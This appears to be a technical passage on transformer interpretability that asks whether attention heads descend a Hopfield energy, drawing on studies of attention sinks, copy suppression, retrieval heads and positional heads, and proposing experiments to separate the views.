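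C = ‖RW‖/(‖R‖ ‖W‖)

If the orientations are random, the average of C² is 1/d for d-dimensional token vectors. Across seven models, between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from this level, some well above it and others well below. In trained models, a head's W_OV is clearly oriented in relation to other heads' W_QK, but this is evidence of communication between heads, not of descent on an energy. Applying C to a single head wouldn't show whether it descends an energy either, because C has no sign, so a head that moves tokens down its energy gradient can have the same C as one that moves them up.

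A suitable measure would be the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

cosine = Σ_ab (W_Q W_O)_ab (W_K W_V^T)_ab / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

The cosine equals 1 only if W_OV is a positive multiple of W_QK. For unrelated matrices, its typical size is 1/d, or 0.0013 in BERT-base. The formula takes little compute because both products in the numerator are only d_k × d_k. The first product describes how the head's output would change its own query, and the second compares the parts of the input that its keys and values depend on. For the idealised induction head, the cosine is zero.

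A low cosine wouldn't prove that a head raises its energy, since the energy can fall even when the head doesn't follow the gradient. To check whether the energy falls, we could run the model on real text and count how often m^T W_QK^T W_OV m is negative, which would break the earlier condition for descent. Here m is the average of the vectors a token attends to. In a rotary model, the count would have to use the matrix for each distance between tokens instead of a single W_QK.

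## What identified heads return

Experiments on trained models have established what some kinds of head do. For these heads, we can ask whether we could have predicted their function from the energy.

### Heads that attend to the first token

Many heads in large language models put most of their attention weight on the first token, whatever the text is about. Researchers described similar behaviour in BERT in 2019. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks in 2023, when they found that a model with sliding-window attention performs well only if it keeps them in its cache.

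Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used 170 prompts to count such heads in three Llama 3.1 models, where the first token is a marker that opens the text. This token received at least 80% of the attention, on average, in 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion and 78% in the 405-billion.

Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters. Those trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as the sink, with almost the same loss, so the marker's meaning doesn't explain the sink. But a model can come to depend on the marker. When the researchers removed it from a model that had always seen it in first place, the sink disappeared and the validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

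These heads usually have very small outputs. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared value vectors in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The first token's value vector was typically between a tenth and a third of the median length in the same head.

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the opening marker otherwise. Barbero and colleagues found that the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

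Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no update is needed. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves this for a task in which the model must act only when a trigger appears. A one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. For models with several layers, the paper proves only that this happens in at least one layer, at some position without a trigger. Attention that uses a ReLU instead of a softmax can do the task without this sink.

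Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks have a broader benefit, keeping a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the opening marker. They also found almost no sinks in models trained on texts of 128 tokens but many in models trained on longer ones.

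#### What the energy says about a sink

The first token's key may be too short to have an energy minimum of its own, even though its high score with the query makes the log-sum-exp term low. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this key is much shorter than the others and gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Suppose a head with β = 1/8 has a first key of length 2 and fifty other keys of length 8, all perpendicular to one another. A query of length 30 in the direction of the first key gives it a score of 7.5 after division and gives the others 0, so the first token gets 97% of the weight. The Hopfield update then replaces the query with a vector slightly shorter than the first key. The first token's score drops to 0.49 and its weight to 3%, and further updates converge near the average of the other fifty keys. (Rescaling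 W_Q and W_K could lengthen the first key and give it a minimum without changing any attention weight.)

The log-sum-exp term does help to explain when the head switches on. Let z_1 be the first token's score after division, and let L be the log-sum-exp of the other scores. Then

total weight on the other tokens = 1/(1 + exp(z_1 − L))

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this formula and describes the sink as an implicit gate. L is −β times the log-sum-exp part of the energy, excluding the first token. In the example, L is 3.9, well below 7.5, so the gate is almost closed. If one of the fifty tokens scored 12 instead of 0, L would be 12 and the gate would let through 99% of the weight.

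A longer text also opens the gate, just as it dilutes a retrieval head's attention. With 5,000 other tokens at a score of 0, L is 8.5 and the gate lets through 73% of the weight. A head that has to stay inactive on long texts therefore needs a higher sink score.

All this concerns only the attention weights. The energy does not depend on the value vectors, so it would be the same if the first token had a long value vector and the head wrote a large update.

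#### Sinks that write something

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that this happens in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They found two groups of sinks in one large model. Sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, so heads attending to them wrote almost nothing. Sinks in deeper layers had values of normal length, and heads attending to them added nearly the same vector to every token, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

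They then intervened on the values. For the first group, replacing a sink's value with zero made little difference to the final patch vectors, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value was disruptive. For the second group, removing the sink's contribution did matter. Changing a value doesn't change the energy, so the energy can't predict these effects.

Language models may not have a clean division between the two kinds. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first token's short value vector tends to point slightly away from the other values, with median cosines between about −0.1 and −0.2. Attending to the first token may therefore subtract a little of what a head usually writes. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process several kinds of media, describes the sink's contribution as a bias shared by all tokens.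 Setting the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero greatly reduced the attention the sink received but didn't improve performance.

### Adding a no-op to the energy

The Hopfield account can make room for heads that do nothing. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Efficient Hopfield Layers for Large Transformer-Based Models*, add one term to the energy:

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log(1 + Σ_j exp(β m_j^T ξ)) + ½ ξ^T ξ + constant

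The 1 is the exponential of a score that is always zero. They obtain it by giving the vectors an extra dimension and placing a "no-op" pattern there, perpendicular to every query. In the original dimensions, this amounts to storing a pattern that consists entirely of zeros. The concave-convex procedure then gives the update

ξ_new = Σ_j exp(β m_j^T ξ) m_j / (1 + Σ_j exp(β m_j^T ξ))

The weights can now sum to less than one. If every score is strongly negative, the output is close to zero, and the head doesn't need a sink token.

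This solves the problem that ordinary sinks pose for the autoassociative reading, because the head returns the pattern that gets the most weight. But Hu and colleagues go too far when they say that the zero pattern naturally corresponds to a local minimum of the energy. A state at the origin has a score of zero with every pattern, so the next update moves it to N/(N + 1) times the mean of the other N patterns. The origin is a fixed point only if those patterns average to zero.

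The new threshold also works differently from a trained sink because the added pattern always scores zero, while a sink's score can vary with the query. To limit the combined weight of fifty other tokens to 5%, a head with the new update has to give each of them a score of about −6.9.

The practical motive is compression, because outliers, a few extremely large activations, make it hard to store a model's numbers with fewer bits. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) had linked these outliers to heads that do close to nothing. Hu and colleagues tested their layers on BERT, the language model OPT, a vision transformer and a Hopfield-based forecasting model. On average, kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the outliers are) fell by more than 22% and the largest activation by more than 26%. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the same change to the softmax cut the attention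 on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

Hu and colleagues credit the modified softmax to Miller (2023), so the energy provided a derivation of an existing formula. This is still a success for the architectural use of Hopfield networks. We learn less from it about existing heads, because an ordinary softmax lacks the extra term and those heads had to build their no-op from a key and a value.

### Heads that write against what they match

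Copy suppression is harder to reconcile with memory. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it is already in the text. The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

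Matching and writing were measured separately across the whole vocabulary. The test of matching used the vector that represents a prediction of a token as the query, and each token's embedding after the first feed-forward layer as the keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own. The match was much weaker when the queries were also built from those embeddings, so the head matches tokens to the model's prediction of the next token rather than just comparing similar tokens.

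To test what the head writes, the researchers calculated how attending to each token changes every logit. In 84.70% of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of an attended token, and only for the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was most strongly predicting. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, and restricting only the tokens preserved 95.2%, so most of the loss came from restricting the output.

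The Hopfield account describes the first half of this behavior well: a prediction of "love" acts as a cue, and the head finds the matching item. But a Hopfield memory would then strengthen the cue, whereas this head weakens it.

We can make the conflict exact in an idealised version. Let u_t be the direction that represents a prediction of token t, and let e_t be the vector by which the head recognises t in the text. If the head matches each u_t with its e_t and writes −u_t, then

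W_QK = a Σ_t u_t e_t^T and W_OV = −b Σ_t u_t e_t^T

for positive numbers a and b, so W_OV is a negative multiple of W_QK. Their cosine is −1. Such a head follows its energy gradient precisely, but uphill, like the head in the earlier three-pattern example whose output matrix was minus the identity. (The real head can only approximate this, since its matrices have rank 64.)

Going uphill is useful here because it corrects overconfidence. The more strongly the model predicts a repeated word, the more the head attends to that word and lowers its score. This suppression also explains some of the model's recovery when researchers remove other heads. In a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the recovery after three name-copying heads were removed. With no copying to suppress, the two heads stopped lowering the correct name's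 score.

Copy suppression doesn't refute the heteroassociative version, because a heteroassociative memory can store "minus love" under the address "love". But we couldn't have predicted the minus sign from the energy.

### Heads that retrieve from long texts

The best evidence for the retrieval view comes from heads that copy facts out of long documents. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked models about it. Whenever a model produced a token from the hidden sentence, they checked whether each head attended most to that same token in the sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence it copies in this way, averaged over about 600 tests.

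In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, between 45% and 73% of heads had a retrieval score of zero, and 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. The same heads kept this function after further training. The scores of a base model and its variants had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between models from different families.

This definition guarantees that the selected heads copy at least some of the time, so disabling them is a more informative test. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads had a much smaller effect. In one example, the hidden sentence was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the model without its retrieval heads produced a fluent recommendation for the beach instead.

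Retrieval heads also matter for more realistic tasks. Disabling them in a version of Mistral 7B reduced accuracy scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% and 23.1% in two conditions, while disabling random heads made no significant difference. Disabling retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, because the model has to refer back to the question, but hardly affected direct answers from knowledge stored in the weights.

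These heads select a position in the text and return its content, as the Hopfield account predicts, but they resemble a memory of pairs more than Hopfield's original network. The model has to find the next token of the hidden sentence before producing it, so the query can't be a damaged copy of that token. The query presumably combines the question with the words already generated, much as an induction head uses the preceding word. Wu and colleagues didn't examine the query-key matrices, so we don't know what the keys contain.

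The retrieval score also depends only on which token gets the most attention, however small its share, so a high score doesn't show that the output is close to a single value vector. With enough competing documents, the share on the right one can fall below 1%, as in the earlier measurements with 10,000 documents.

In some errors, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, as a memory does when a competing pattern has a higher score. When the model made up an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token, the sink. In the gate formula, this happens when the combined scores of all the other tokens are too low to outweigh the sink. An ordinary Hopfield network would instead return a wrong pattern or a blend, so this failure better fits the version with an added no-op.

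Later work complicates the idea of a fixed set of retrieval heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that Wu and colleagues' test can miss heads that find relevant passages by meaning without copying them word for word. *DySCO* (2026) therefore chooses heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant context.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that heads' retrieval scores fluctuate from one token to the next during generation. Disabling the heads active at a given step severely reduced performance, and a fixed set of heads could not replace them. The fluctuation is compatible with the Hopfield energy, since every token brings a new query and adds a key. But the theory doesn't predict which heads will take part at a given step, because each head has its own energy and the theory doesn't connect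 them.

### Heads that attend by position

Some heads attend by position and apparently ignore what the tokens are. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token and one in the last layer that attends to the current token. Both rely mainly on the pairs of coordinates that rotary embeddings rotate fastest. The paper proves that these embeddings allow such patterns to be arbitrarily sharp, and that no head without positional encoding can learn them.

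Suppose every token has the same key before rotation, and the query matches it best at a distance of one token. If the head used only the fastest pair, which turns by 1 radian per token, the score at distance Δ would be proportional to cos(Δ − 1). The token seven places back would then score 96% as high as the previous one, because six radians is almost a full turn. The next pair, in a head with 64-dimensional keys, turns by 0.75 radians per token. Using both pairs equally cuts the score at distance seven to 37% of the maximum. But over 25 tokens both pairs turn through nearly a whole number of turns, so the token 26 places back scores 99% as high as the previous one. Adding a third pair, which turns by 0.56 radians per token, cuts that to 69%. The previous token always scores highest, because a pair that turns by 1 radian per token never returns to exactly the same angle. Scaling up the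 scores enough therefore makes the softmax put almost all its weight on that token.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) extends the analysis to every head in a model, scoring each on how strongly it responds to position and to the tokens themselves. Higher frequencies generally go with positional behaviour and lower ones with token-dependent behaviour. Some heads score high on both.

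A positional head's energy, calculated from the rotated keys, gives the correct attention weights, but the head retrieves by position, whereas Hopfield's memory retrieves by content. If we replaced every word in the text, an ideal positional head would still attend to the same positions and return whatever was now there.

Such heads can still help build a content-addressable memory, since a previous-token head can serve as the earlier of the two heads in an induction circuit.

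The four kinds of head compare as follows:

| Head | What it matches | What it writes | How well the energy account fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token | A direction that many queries share | Almost nothing, or the same vector for every token | Helps explain when the head is active, but not what it writes |
| Copy suppression | The word the model is about to predict | A vector that lowers that word's logit | Matching fits, but the ideal head moves up the energy gradient |
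| Long-context retrieval | A passage relevant to the current step | A token from that passage | Best fit, as a memory of pairs |
| Positional | A certain distance from the current token | Whatever is at that distance | Gives the weights, but the search isn't by content |

### Tests that would separate the views

The clearest test of whether heads compute by settling into a minimum is to repeat their updates. *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* reports near-chance accuracy for converged attention, but it tested small models trained on a synthetic task, not the heads of a language model. The models received a noisy copy of one of 4, 8 or 16 stored patterns and had to identify the original. With 16 patterns and the lower of two noise levels, accuracy was 46.5% with one update, against a theoretical ceiling of 58.1%. It was 6.7% for models trained to use the converged state, and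 guessing would give 6.3%.

The paper's conclusion that the failure is structural is too strong. At this noise level, β = 4 gives the best one-step estimate. With 16 perpendicular patterns, repeated updates at that β take even an exact copy of a stored pattern to the mean of all 16, so accuracy at chance is unsurprising. At a much larger β, one update would land almost exactly on the pattern most similar to the query, and further updates would stay there. Because the patterns all have the same length, that pattern is also the most probable answer, so the converged network should come close to the ceiling. The experiment shows that training didn't find this solution, even with two ways of calculating the gradients.

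No published study seems to have applied an identified head's update repeatedly in a pretrained language model. We could do this by adding the head's output to the current token and letting the same head attend again, with the other tokens fixed. The result would depend only on W_QK and W_OV. Feeding the average key back in as the next query wouldn't be a fair test, because the result would depend on the arbitrary scale of queries and keys.

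The known heads would respond differently to extra passes. A copy-suppression head should attend less to the suppressed word on each pass. A first-token head that writes almost nothing would barely change, and a positional head would keep attending to the same place, although neither has retrieved anything by content. So stable attention wouldn't be enough to confirm the retrieval view. A retrieval head would also have to keep attending to its target when we moved that target elsewhere in the text, and the extra passes would have to leave the model's predictions intact.

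A second test would replace a head's output with its energy gradient. We would substitute γ W_QK Σ_j p_j x_j for W_OV Σ_j p_j x_j in one head at a time, choose γ to minimise the model's loss, and compare the result with removing the head and with using a random matrix of the same size. With rotary embeddings, each attended token would need the W_QK for its distance from the current token. If heads work by lowering their energies, a positive γ should preserve much of their effect.

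The closest existing experiment, in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, trained new models to write the gradient from the start, so the rest of each network could adapt. GPT-2 Small would be convenient for trying the replacement in an already trained model, since it doesn't use rotary embeddings and McDougall and colleagues have already measured one of its heads in detail. For that head, the best γ should be negative.
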